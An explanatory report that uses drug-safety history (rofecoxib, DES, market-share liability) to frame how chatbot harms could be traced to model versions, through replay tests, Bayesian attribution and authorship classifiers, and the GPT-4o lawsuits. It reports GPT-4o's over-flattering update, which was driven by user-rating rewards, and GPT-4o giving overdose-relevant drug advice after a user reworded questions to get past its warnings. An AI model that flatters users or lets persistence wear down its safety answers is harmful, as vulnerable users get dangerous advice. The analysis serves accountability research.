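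If three years is the better estimate, the records would have revealed the risk in May 2002. By then, the VIGOR results were almost two years old, and the FDA had changed the label in April. So for rofecoxib, health records would mainly have helped settle the argument over naproxen, which would still have been valuable.

The FDA did try this. Its scientists began discussing a study with the health insurer and hospital group Kaiser Permanente in 2001, and the agency paid part of the cost that August. David Graham, one of the FDA scientists, presented the findings in August 2004 and handed in the first draft of a full report on 30 September, the day rofecoxib left the market. The study, which had to be set up from scratch, had taken three years.

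The FDA created its Sentinel System in 2008 to make these searches routine. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but store them in a common format, so the FDA can send them all the same query and combine the results. By 2016 Sentinel covered 178 million people, according to Patadia and colleagues.

Analysts can find signs of a drug's harm without knowing which patients took it. *The Tell-Tale Heart* compared national prescriptions for rofecoxib and a similar drug, celecoxib, with hospital stays for heart attacks. Those stays rose by 18.5 percent while rofecoxib was on sale. They also closely followed the rise and fall in prescriptions, unlike stays for appendicitis and pneumonia. But cardiologists widened the definition of a heart attack in 2000, which would also have raised the count. National trends like these can support a suspicion of harm but are weak evidence that a drug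 caused it.

### Diethylstilbestrol: cancers in the next generation

All these methods work best when the harm appears within a few years and affects the person who took the drug. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, harmed people whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Doctors prescribed it from the 1940s to prevent miscarriages. A large trial in Chicago showed in 1953 that it didn't work, but many doctors went on prescribing it.

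In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston treated several young women for a cancer of the vagina that was almost unknown at their age. One patient's mother had taken DES while pregnant with her and asked whether it could be the cause. Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) tested the idea in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. They compared each of eight patients, aged 15 to 22, with four healthy women born in the same hospital within a few days of her, and interviewed all 40 mothers.

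| | Mother took DES during the pregnancy | Mother did not |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the cancer | 7 | 1 |
| Healthy women | 0 | 32 |

If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of all seven exposed daughters being among the eight patients would be about one in 2.3 million. The researchers also asked about other possible causes, such as smoking, but seven of the patients' mothers had smoked and so had 21 of the other 32. More of the patients' mothers had lost an earlier pregnancy, as expected, because doctors often prescribed DES after such a loss. In November 1971 the FDA warned doctors not to give the drug to pregnant women.

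Eight cases were enough to link DES to the cancer because the disease was so rare in young women that doctors noticed a handful of patients, and the link was so strong. Rofecoxib roughly doubled the rate of a common harm, and establishing that took a trial of 2,586 people. The harm from DES still went undetected for much longer, because nobody could have found the cancers before the daughters grew up. Later studies put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters. If DES had caused an ordinary cancer in middle age at the same rate, doctors might well never have noticed the link.

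The study also depended on the mothers' memories and on old medical records. Women usually remember whether they took medicine to save a pregnancy, but few people will remember twenty years later which chatbot they asked about chest pain.

### Who pays when nobody can name the manufacturer?

A rofecoxib user knew that Merck had made the drug but could not easily prove that it had caused a particular heart attack. Many DES daughters had good evidence that DES had caused their illness but did not know which company had made the DES their mothers took. Around 200 companies had sold it, many under no brand name, and pharmacists often supplied whichever version they had in stock. By the time the daughters fell ill, many pharmacies had thrown away their records. Courts normally require claimants to show which company's product injured them, and most of these women would have lost under that rule.

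In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California devised another rule, *market-share liability*. A daughter could sue without identifying the manufacturer if the defendants had together sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each defendant would pay a part of the damages equal to its share of that market, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took.

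Suppose the damages are $1 million and the daughter sues three companies with market shares of 40, 25 and 15 percent. They pay $400,000, $250,000 and $150,000. In a later case, *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the same court confirmed that companies don't have to cover the shares of companies outside the lawsuit, so the daughter doesn't receive the remaining $200,000. A company will often pay someone who was never exposed to its pills, but over many cases its payments should come close to the harm it caused. The majority in the earlier case also reasoned that companies that had sold a harmful drug should bear the cost of the missing evidence, rather than an innocent patient.

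The California judges split four to three. The dissenters objected that the rule makes companies liable without proof that they caused the injury, and the highest courts of Missouri and Illinois later rejected it for similar reasons. The rule is also hard to apply, because a court has to decide whether the relevant market is a city, a state or the whole country, and then reconstruct sales from decades earlier. New York's highest court chose the national market in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It went further than California by holding companies liable even if they could prove that the mother had not taken their pills, because it based liability on the risk they had created for the public.

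The rule also works only if the products are equally dangerous. Manufacturers made DES to the same formula, so a company with 40 percent of sales probably caused about 40 percent of the cancers. AI models differ much more. If two chatbots each had half the users but one gave a harmful answer ten times as often, it would cause about 91 percent of the harm, yet its developer would pay only half the damages if they were divided by market share. The rule would fit better where several companies offer the same freely downloadable model with the same settings. For different versions, a court would need an estimate of how often each one gave the harmful answer.

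### Batch numbers, and how often they go missing

For some medicines, even the manufacturer's name is not precise enough. Biological medicines, such as vaccines, insulin and antibodies, come from living cells, and small changes in production can alter their effects. In 1998 the manufacturer of Eprex, a treatment for anaemia, replaced a stabilising ingredient. Over the next few years, an unusual number of patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from producing red blood cells. Because the product had kept its name, investigators needed to know when it had changed and which patients had received the new formulation. Investigators of AI harms would face the same task if a developer changed the model behind a chatbot but kept the chatbot's name.

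Each batch of a biological medicine has a number, printed on the package, that can be used to find the factory's records for that batch. Since 2012, European Union law has required member states to take steps to identify both the name and the batch number of any biological medicine in a report of a suspected side effect. Recording the batch number is the closest equivalent in medicine to recording a model version.

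In practice the batch number is usually missing. In *Traceability of Biopharmaceuticals in Spontaneous Reporting Systems* (2013), Vermeer and colleagues found one for only about a quarter of the suspected biological medicines in reports from 2004 to 2010 in the FDA's database. The product's name was much easier to establish. The gap is understandable, because the doctor who sees the reaction is often not the person who gave the injection, and the package may have been thrown away weeks earlier.

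The United States tracks vaccines more reliably. Federal law requires whoever gives certain vaccines to write the manufacturer and lot number in the patient's permanent record at the time, while the vial is still at hand. Infections from blood transfusions can take years to appear, and European law requires blood services and hospitals to keep records linking donors to recipients for at least 30 years.

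Chatbot users are even less likely to be able to supply a version number afterwards, since many never see one. But a developer's software can attach the number to each answer automatically, which would take far less work than having nurses copy numbers from vials. The number would have to remain available to the user or an investigator after the developer deleted the conversation.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

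A rofecoxib tablet from 2004 contained the same molecule as one from 1999, so analysts could pool five years of patient data. A chatbot can change several times in that period, and even a fixed version may answer the same question differently on different days. Splitting the data by version makes each group more uniform but smaller. If it takes three years of records to establish a modest increase in risk, a version retired after one year may never provide enough data unless it has far more users.

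Analysts could combine data on related versions of a model, but they would first have to check that the versions fail in the same way. Drazen concluded from trials of three COX-2 inhibitors that the whole class of drugs endangered the heart, but those drugs all blocked the same enzyme. Two versions of a model may share a name and much of their training and still give opposite advice about the same symptom.

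Drug exposure can also be measured by dose. Moslemzadeh and colleagues could separate patients by milligrams per day and months of treatment, and found a clearly higher rate only after three months of continuous use. A risk that grows with exposure is useful evidence of a cause. Chatbot use has no equivalent unit. Time spent talking to a chatbot may matter for emotional dependence, but a single wrong answer about a medicine can do all the damage, no matter how many harmless conversations came before it.

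Most of medicine's methods for finding late harms rely on a doctor's prescription and a hospital's record of the outcome for the same identifiable patient. The largest practical gap for AI is that no comparable system connects what people ask a chatbot with what later happens to their health, money or work, and many people would object to one. Drugs sold without a prescription are a closer match to chatbots, and regulators find them harder to follow because they also lack these linked records.

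An AI developer's logs are better evidence of exposure than prescriptions are, because a log contains the exact words the user received, while a prescription doesn't show whether the patient swallowed the tablets. But if the developer deletes a model's weights, investigators can't recreate the same version from a description of how it was trained, whereas a chemist can still make DES from its formula more than fifty years after the FDA's warning.

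## The bromide poisoning: a harm with no chat log and no known model version

Developers could attach a version number to every answer, but the doctors in one widely reported poisoning didn't have the answer or know which model version gave it. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history, and at first he didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors held him involuntarily.

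A blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results didn't fit. The usual laboratory test for chloride also reacts to bromide, a similar chemical. After talking to poison specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning. His bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, about 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromism was common in the early twentieth century, when many sedatives contained bromide, but doctors now rarely see it.

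Once he had improved, the man said that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

The discovery lag was probably not much longer than those three months, far shorter than for rofecoxib. As with DES, the illness was rare enough to stand out. The patient also remembered where he had looked for advice and told his doctors. If the substitute had only raised his blood pressure, probably no one would have asked him about a chatbot.

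The doctors did not have the chat log, and they don't explain why. They inferred from the timeline that the man had used "ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0", but they don't date the conversation, so readers can't check the inference or narrow it to one version. It is also unclear what the chatbot told him. According to the case report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". ChatGPT may have given that caveat and he ignored it, or the doctors may have been guessing at what the reply meant. Anderson (2025), in *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide*, points out that the chatbot may never have told him to do what he did.

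### What the doctors' own question showed

The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

This shows that version 3.5 could mention bromide in answer to such a question, which makes the patient's account more plausible. But it doesn't show that 3.5 gave him that answer, or that it would usually do so. He may have asked something different. If he had said he was planning meals, the chatbot might have warned him, and if he had been asking about cleaning products, bromide could have been a reasonable suggestion. The doctors acknowledge that nobody will ever know exactly what he read, because each reply depends on what the user wrote earlier.

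"A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence" describes only one reply from ChatGPT 3.5. If the question was asked only once, the result is compatible with 3.5 mentioning bromide anywhere from about 3 percent to 100 percent of the time. The paper doesn't report asking ChatGPT 4.0, the other version the patient may have used. The reply therefore can't help decide between the two, because 4.0 might mention bromide just as often.

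Two journalists asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride in August 2025 and got different answers. Al-Sibai's *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself* reports that when the news site 404 Media asked "what can chloride be replaced with?", ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide. ChatGPT asked for more context but gave no warning. Anderson asked how to replace chloride in his diet. ChatGPT first asked him to clarify his goal, and it listed bromide only as an option for cleaning or disinfecting. The safer answer may have been due to the mention of diet, a different model version, or chance.

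Some retellings made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the doctors tested "the same question" and that the chatbot "once again" suggested bromide, although nobody knows what the patient asked or what he was told. He could have found the idea elsewhere. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, recommended the compound for epilepsy and suggested that patients use it in food instead of common salt, because it tastes much the same.

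### How to run a replay test

A *replay test* means asking a stored model version the same or similar questions many times to see how often it gives the harmful output. The test is possible only if the developer has kept the old weights and lets somebody run them.

Investigators should decide what counts as harmful before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can push the rate of harmful replies up or down without meaning to when they classify borderline cases. The reply the doctors received is a borderline case, since it mentioned bromide and said that context mattered but did not warn against eating it. One workable rule would be to count any reply that offers bromide as a substitute for salt in food, or that offers it without stating a use and without warning that it is poisonous.

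They then need many samples, because a model's replies are partly random. If 2 replies out of 10 are harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. If 20 out of 100 are harmful, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 percent. Even if all 100 are harmless, the true rate could still be up to about 3 percent, which could injure many people if the chatbot has millions of users.

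*Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, a study by Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), could serve as a template, although its subject was pseudo-science. They asked more than 25 model versions to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist argument from 0 to 100. They repeated each question 20 to 30 times through the API, the connection that programmers use, and set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to zero. Even at this most predictable setting, GPT-5.1 Chat refused to give a rating in 6 of 20 runs, so a single run can mislead.

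The study also included two control statements, one well established and one long refuted. Every model rated the first between 95 and 100 and the second between 0 and 5, so a general inability to do the task does not explain the large differences over the ethnonationalist argument. In the bromide case, a useful control would be to ask each model version directly whether sodium bromide is safe to eat. If a version answers correctly but still offers bromide to someone planning meals, it has the relevant knowledge and fails to apply it.

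Investigators also need to vary the wording, since nobody has the original question. They could write one set of questions that mention food, another that mention cleaning and a third that mention neither, and include some longer conversations. They should report a rate for each set, because an average would hide the differences suggested by Anderson's answer.

The settings should match the original product as closely as possible. In February 2026, Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast through the API and on the website. It gave the argument an average score of 75 through the API but 5.5 on the website, where 13 of 15 replies were a bare zero. GPT-4.1 had also given lower scores on the website (12.6 against 34.7), while Gemini 3 Pro gave higher ones there (35.7 against 15), so no single correction can turn API results into an estimate of what website users saw. The researchers also gave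 up on a service that resells access to many models, because its results differed from the developers' own by up to 10 points.

Before starting, investigators can check that a service is running the version it names. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), researchers asked 165 models for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Each model favours certain answers, and the pattern serves as its fingerprint. The researchers could check a model's identity with roughly a hundred of these questions, at an error rate below 11 percent. The check requires a reference fingerprint and a working model, so it can't identify the source of an old reply.

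Finally, the test should include every version the user might have used, plus a later one. If the later version suggests bromide just as often, the developer has not fixed the problem and current users are still at risk. If the rate has fallen to almost zero, testing only the current chatbot would have missed the problem in the old one.

### From replay rates to a probability

Replay rates alone don't show which version a user probably had. A version that often gives the harmful reply is an unlikely source if hardly anyone was using it. Bayes' rule combines the two facts:

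P(version given output) is proportional to P(version used) × P(output given version)

Suppose version A handled 70 percent of conversations at the time and version B handled 30 percent. In a replay test, A gives the harmful reply 20 percent of the time and B gives it 5 percent of the time.

| | Share of use | Harmful replies | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 70% | 20% | 0.140 | 90% |
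| Version B | 30% | 5% | 0.015 | 10% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.155. If the replay rates come from 100 runs of each version, they are uncertain, and version A's figure could range from about 72 percent, using the rates least favourable to it, to about 98 percent, using the most favourable.

Other facts about the user can matter more than extra runs. Each row below changes one thing in the original example.

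| New information | Probability that version A gave the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| The user was a paying subscriber, and 80% of subscribers' conversations went to version B | 50% |
| The user mentioned food, and both versions give the harmful reply 2% of the time when users do so | 70% |
| There is a 40% chance that neither version gave the reply, because the user misremembered or read the idea elsewhere | 54% |

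A billing record could therefore outweigh most of the evidence from the replay test. When both versions fail equally often, the test adds no information, and the probability returns to A's share of use. The last row is the most relevant to the bromide case, because the simple calculation assumes that one of the versions gave the harmful reply. It also doesn't address whether the user would have come to harm anyway.

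Normally only the developer has the usage figures, which need to cover the right dates and the right kind of customer. A court adapting market-share liability to chatbots would also need these figures.

### When the replay differs from the original

Memory is the hardest feature to reproduce. If a chatbot remembers that someone owns a hot tub, it may interpret a question about chloride as one about cleaning. A replay from a new account measures how the version answers a user with no stored history. Investigators can invent plausible histories and see how much the rate changes, but if it changes a lot, they can only give a wide range.

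The instructions given to a model can also change without notice. When Scarso and colleagues tested Grok 4 on its website around the end of October 2025, its ratings ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33. Within two weeks they had settled between 70 and 75. xAI had documented no new version, and the average through the API was 24.8 both times. The researchers attribute the change to a silent update. Elon Musk had shared a post about changes to Grok's system prompts on 7 November, but the company never confirmed the cause. A replay under the November settings would have misrepresented what users saw in October, even with identical weights.

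Such errors may not cancel out. Developers often respond to a publicised failure by adding a warning or a filter, so a replay with current settings tends to understate how often the old product failed.

Unstable aliases such as OpenAI's "chat-latest" affect both halves of the calculation. The name "opus" in Anthropic's coding tool also switches without notice to the current Claude Opus version, according to *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026). If a user's record contains only the alias, it is of little use without a date, and investigators who run the replay through the alias will test the current version by mistake.

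Researchers whose work is collecting chatbot outputs can also lose track of which model version produced them. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, analysed 6,324 stored chatbot answers. The files for one group of Grok answers did not include a model version, so the label "Grok" may cover two different models.

### Can the text itself identify the version?

The man with bromism had no saved reply, but another victim might have a screenshot. Models have recognisable habits of wording and layout, and researchers can now often use them to identify the company behind a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave AI models single stories, news articles and opinion pieces and asked which model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the correct company for 98 percent of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and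 Google models. For eight other companies, the best accuracy was 35 percent, and models usually mistook texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's.

That would not have helped the doctors, because both of their candidate models came from OpenAI. Telling versions apart is harder. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on replies to 799 prompts and tested them on one reply at a time.

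| Task | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families | 81% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini | 79% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash or its 0731 release | 67% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 50% |

The two DeepSeek models are the closest match to a routine update, and the classifier got them wrong a third of the time. Evidence this unreliable changes the probabilities only a little. In the invented example, version A accounted for 70 percent of use. If the classifier is equally accurate for both versions, a result pointing to A would raise its probability from 70 to 82 percent. A result pointing to B would lower it to 54 percent, so A would still be the more likely source.

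There is some evidence on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models the doctors had in mind. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes a seven-way test that included both and reached a correlation of up to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The review adds that such methods do worse on short texts.

The amount of text needed to identify a model depends on how much the text has been altered. Given the first 800 characters of an answer, perhaps 130 words, Żatuchin's classifier picked the right one of five systems 97.8 percent of the time. But those were different products, not successive versions of one, and the classifier reached 95.8 percent from layout alone. Modarres and colleagues tested a much harder case, using replies that another model had paraphrased and stripping out formatting and punctuation. With 50 words of such text, accuracy across the eight families was only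 22 to 27 percent. Investigators would have even less to work with if a patient retold a chatbot's advice from memory.

Detection also depends on the kind of request. Modarres and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts from a source it had not seen. It identified 95 percent of replies that argued a point or gave advice, but only 36 percent of rewritten passages. A question about replacing salt is a request for advice, so an unedited answer would be relatively easy to identify.

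A change in settings can make the method fail completely. Żatuchin held back a group of answers the systems had produced with web search on, many of them to prompts that asked for sources. The classifier had learned Grok's style from answers collected under other conditions, and it recognised none of the 120 Grok answers in this group.

A single short reply may therefore suggest which company's model wrote it, but will rarely show which version. Methods that identify exact versions more reliably need to query a live model. Żatuchin cites one, LLMmap, which distinguished 42 versions with over 95 percent accuracy by sending each one eight specially written prompts.

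These classifiers also select from a fixed list, so they will identify the wrong model if the true source is missing. Investigators need examples of a retired version's writing to add it to the list. Modarres and colleagues plan to publish more than 15,000 outputs from the models they tested. Such a collection remains useful after a service closes, but it can only include versions that somebody sampled while they were running.

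## GPT-4o: lawsuits that arrived after the model was retired

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. His ChatGPT account contained 18 months of conversations that repeatedly returned to drugs. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, his parents could read what the chatbot had said. They sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026, after the company had retired GPT-4o, the model they blame for his death.

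### The model's dates and the lawsuits' dates

| Date | GPT-4o | Deaths and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches the model | |
| 11 April 2025 | | Adam Raine dies, aged 16 |
| 24–25 April 2025 | OpenAI releases an over-flattering update | |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw the update | |
| 31 May 2025 | | Sam Nelson dies |
| August 2025 | OpenAI removes the model when it launches GPT-5, then restores it | Raine's parents sue on 26 August, 137 days after his death |
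| November 2025 | | Seven more lawsuits arrive in one day |
| 3 February 2026 | | A judge coordinates 12 cases |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires the model from ChatGPT | |
| 3 April 2026 | Access ends for businesses' customised chatbots | |
| 12 May 2026 | | Nelson's parents sue, 346 days after his death and 88 days after the retirement |
| 11 June 2026 | | Lawyers date a complaint over the suicide of Alice Carrier |
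| 14 October 2026 | | Four more people or families sue |

OpenAI (2026) announced the February retirement 15 days ahead. It said that newer models now had the warmth people liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the old model each day. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, presents the retirement as a response to eight lawsuits, a reason OpenAI did not give. The retirement applied only to ChatGPT; programmers could still use the model through the API, according to a June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

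The filing dates are a poor measure of how long the harm took to discover. SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) reports that Nelson's mother, Leila Turner-Scott, opened his computer about three weeks after his death to look for his friends' contact details and found his last conversation with ChatGPT. She spent more than 40 hours reading his chats and told the newspaper that she didn't have the energy to sue. Most of the 346 days therefore passed after she connected ChatGPT to his death.

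OpenAI's systems may have held a warning sign almost a year before Nelson died. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), which summarizes the family's complaint, reports that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his drug problem by 3 June 2024.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

The April 2025 update made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

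OpenAI had changed the part of training in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and high-scoring kinds of reply become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

Several checks then failed to stop the release:

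| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Staff who tried the model before release | Some felt its behaviour was "slightly" off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over its testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial and the new reward signal both measured how people felt about a reply soon after reading it, so flattering but bad advice could well get a thumbs up. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

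OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

### Why the rollback settled so little

Raine died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. Nelson died more than a month after the company withdrew it, and none of the exchanges for which SFGATE and PPC Land give dates took place during the few days it was live. If GPT-4o contributed to these deaths, it probably did so through versions that OpenAI considered normal.

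The rollback returned users to one of those versions. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but had also released it without a specific test for sycophancy. The company said its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the concern predated the update.

Excessive flattery is obvious within days because millions of people see it at once, but emotional dependence can take months to develop, and each affected user may look like an isolated case. Withdrawing a version after less than a week reveals almost nothing about the effects of talking to a similar version every night for a year. Researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different model or none. After the rollback, OpenAI moved GPT-4o traffic back to a single earlier version, which left few users for such a comparison.

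Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported how mental health clinicians rated replies from GPT-4o and a new version of GPT-5 in deliberately difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o about suicide and self-harm, 42 percent fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 39 percent fewer about other serious mental health problems. This supports the claim that a safer design was possible, but it doesn't measure how many people GPT-4o's answers harmed.

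### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI gave three estimates in the October 2025 publication, including the one for suicidal planning. The last column shows each percentage applied to the 800 million weekly users that SFGATE reports.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
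| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Small errors could also distort the estimates because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, most of the figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI accepts some false alarms because a stricter detector would miss more real cases. The clinicians who rated the chatbot's replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

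These numbers don't show whether ChatGPT causes crises. Many people in distress turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and OpenAI gave no comparable rate for people who don't use one. It also didn't break the figures down by model. GPT-5 was the default by then, so the estimates don't describe the period when Raine and Nelson were using GPT-4o. Weekly figures since the launch, with a separate rate for each version, would at least have shown whether signs of crisis became more common after an update.

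### One user's log, before and after GPT-4o

Nelson's parents base much of their case against GPT-4o on a change in how ChatGPT answered their son. According to the complaint, an earlier model refused to advise him on drugs, but GPT-4o began coaching him in their use. This argument compares one person's history before and after the model changed, much as the rofecoxib study compared patients with their own past. Such a comparison can mislead if something else changes around the same time as the model.

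The conversations described by SFGATE and PPC Land include these:

| Date | Model | Opening reply | Later replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2023 | Before GPT-4o | Refused to discuss a dose of kratom, a herbal drug with opioid-like effects | None, because he closed the page |
| 9 April 2024 | Before GPT-4o | Refused to discuss recreational drugs | Not reported |
| 3 February 2025 | GPT-4o | Warned that combining a high dose of Xanax, a sedative, with cannabis was unsafe | Gave specific advice after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount" |
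| 17 May 2025 | GPT-4o | Called his Xanax overdose a life-threatening emergency | Over ten hours, advised him on lowering his tolerance and reassured him about blurred vision |

GPT-4o's opening replies in this table are fairly cautious, and the harmful advice came after Nelson rephrased his questions or persisted. The older model might also have given harmful advice if he had persisted in November 2023, but he gave up after one refusal. A fair comparison would compare the two models' opening replies separately from their replies to reworded questions.

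There are also few dated examples. A model that answered half of such questions would still refuse two in a row a quarter of the time. The last refusal in the table is from April 2024, and the earliest dated example of drug advice in the two accounts is from 1 December, when ChatGPT set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another. OpenAI launched GPT-4o about a month into that gap of almost eight months, so these examples alone can't show that the change happened at the launch. The full log might show this if someone who didn't know the dates classified every reply to a drug question and an analyst then checked whether the refusals stopped in mid-May.

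The name "GPT-4o" also covered several versions of the model, because OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, each with further training. The December advice and the advice he received on the night he died may have come from different weights.

### What else changed

The complaint alleges that when GPT-4o launched, OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, included instructions to "inform – not influence" on topics such as drug use and to avoid sounding judgmental. These instructions are a reason to expect the apparent difference in the log. They also make it harder to attribute that difference to the weights alone, because OpenAI uses its rules both to train models and to judge them. This may matter little to the family's lawsuit, because OpenAI wrote the rules and trained the model.

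ChatGPT's memory feature recorded Nelson's drug problem three weeks after GPT-4o launched, so the new model and the stored information appeared in his log at almost the same time. SFGATE reports that the memory was full by the time he died. The complaint argues that ChatGPT used it to personalise its drug advice when it should have steered him towards professional help. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

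After Raine's parents sued, an OpenAI spokesperson said that safeguards can "become less reliable in long interactions" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). Nelson's conversation of 17 May fits this explanation, because the replies became less cautious within hours while the model presumably stayed the same. The complaint adds that OpenAI limited how much earlier text GPT-4o could take into account, so the model could no longer use its own earlier warnings.

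Nelson's messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before his death. If one message in a hundred drew a harmful reply, he would have received one every two or three months at 40 messages a month and 14 a month at 1,400, even if the model never changed. He was also using more drugs and had become better at getting answers. He presented questions as theoretical, ordered ChatGPT not to dodge them, and once asked it to leave out the dangers because he didn't want to worry. However, his family argues that ChatGPT encouraged his drug use and his dependence on the chatbot. If they are right, some of the change in his behavior was part of the harm, and adjusting for it would make GPT-4o look safer than it was.

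The log suggests that GPT-4o was plausibly more willing than its predecessor to give drug advice, but it can't show how much of the change was due to the model. Replay tests could help. Testers could try his later wording on the older model, and ask GPT-4o his questions with and without the stored memories.

OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT "that is no longer available", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). The version's retirement is reassuring only if the version was the problem. If memory or long conversations caused it, a newer model with the same features could fail in the same way.

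Two days after the Nelson lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next. In OpenAI's internal tests on the default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, so it may not help someone who wants to avoid an overdose and asks how to combine drugs.

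According to *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice*, OpenAI also told Scripps News that ChatGPT had refused to help at first and gave the information only after further prompts. The refusal OpenAI quoted closely resembles the one from November 2023. If it is the same reply, it came from a model that preceded GPT-4o and supports the family's comparison. Turner-Scott answered that the company had called GPT-4o safe as well.

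### From the answer to the death

The family still has to show that GPT-4o's answers contributed to Nelson's death, even if it was more dangerous than the earlier model. Just after midnight on 31 May, he told ChatGPT that he had taken a large amount of kratom and asked whether Xanax would relieve the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and told him to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants, such as alcohol. It then suggested a small dose. A toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom.

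One of the family's lawyers describes this exchange less carefully in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, saying that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without "even the most basic warning" that they could be fatal together. But according to PPC Land, the complaint itself quotes ChatGPT warning, earlier in the same conversation, that mixing sedatives in this way is "how people stop breathing". The better-supported allegation is that the chatbot identified the danger and gave him a dose anyway.

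Nelson died from a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. His blood alcohol level was 0.125 percent, well above the US drink-driving limit, so he had not followed the condition about alcohol. He may also have taken a stronger drug related to kratom. The log is excellent evidence of what he read, but not of how much Xanax he took or whether he would have taken it without the reply. He appears to have combined Xanax and kratom two weeks earlier, on a day when ChatGPT had also told him that Xanax could ease the nausea. If ChatGPT had refused throughout, he might have used fewer drugs, or he might have looked for doses on Reddit.

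A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars AI companies from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but plaintiffs must still prove the harm. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) quotes the Nelson complaint as saying that OpenAI will be liable "if plaintiffs prove they were harmed" by its product.

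### Where the cases stand

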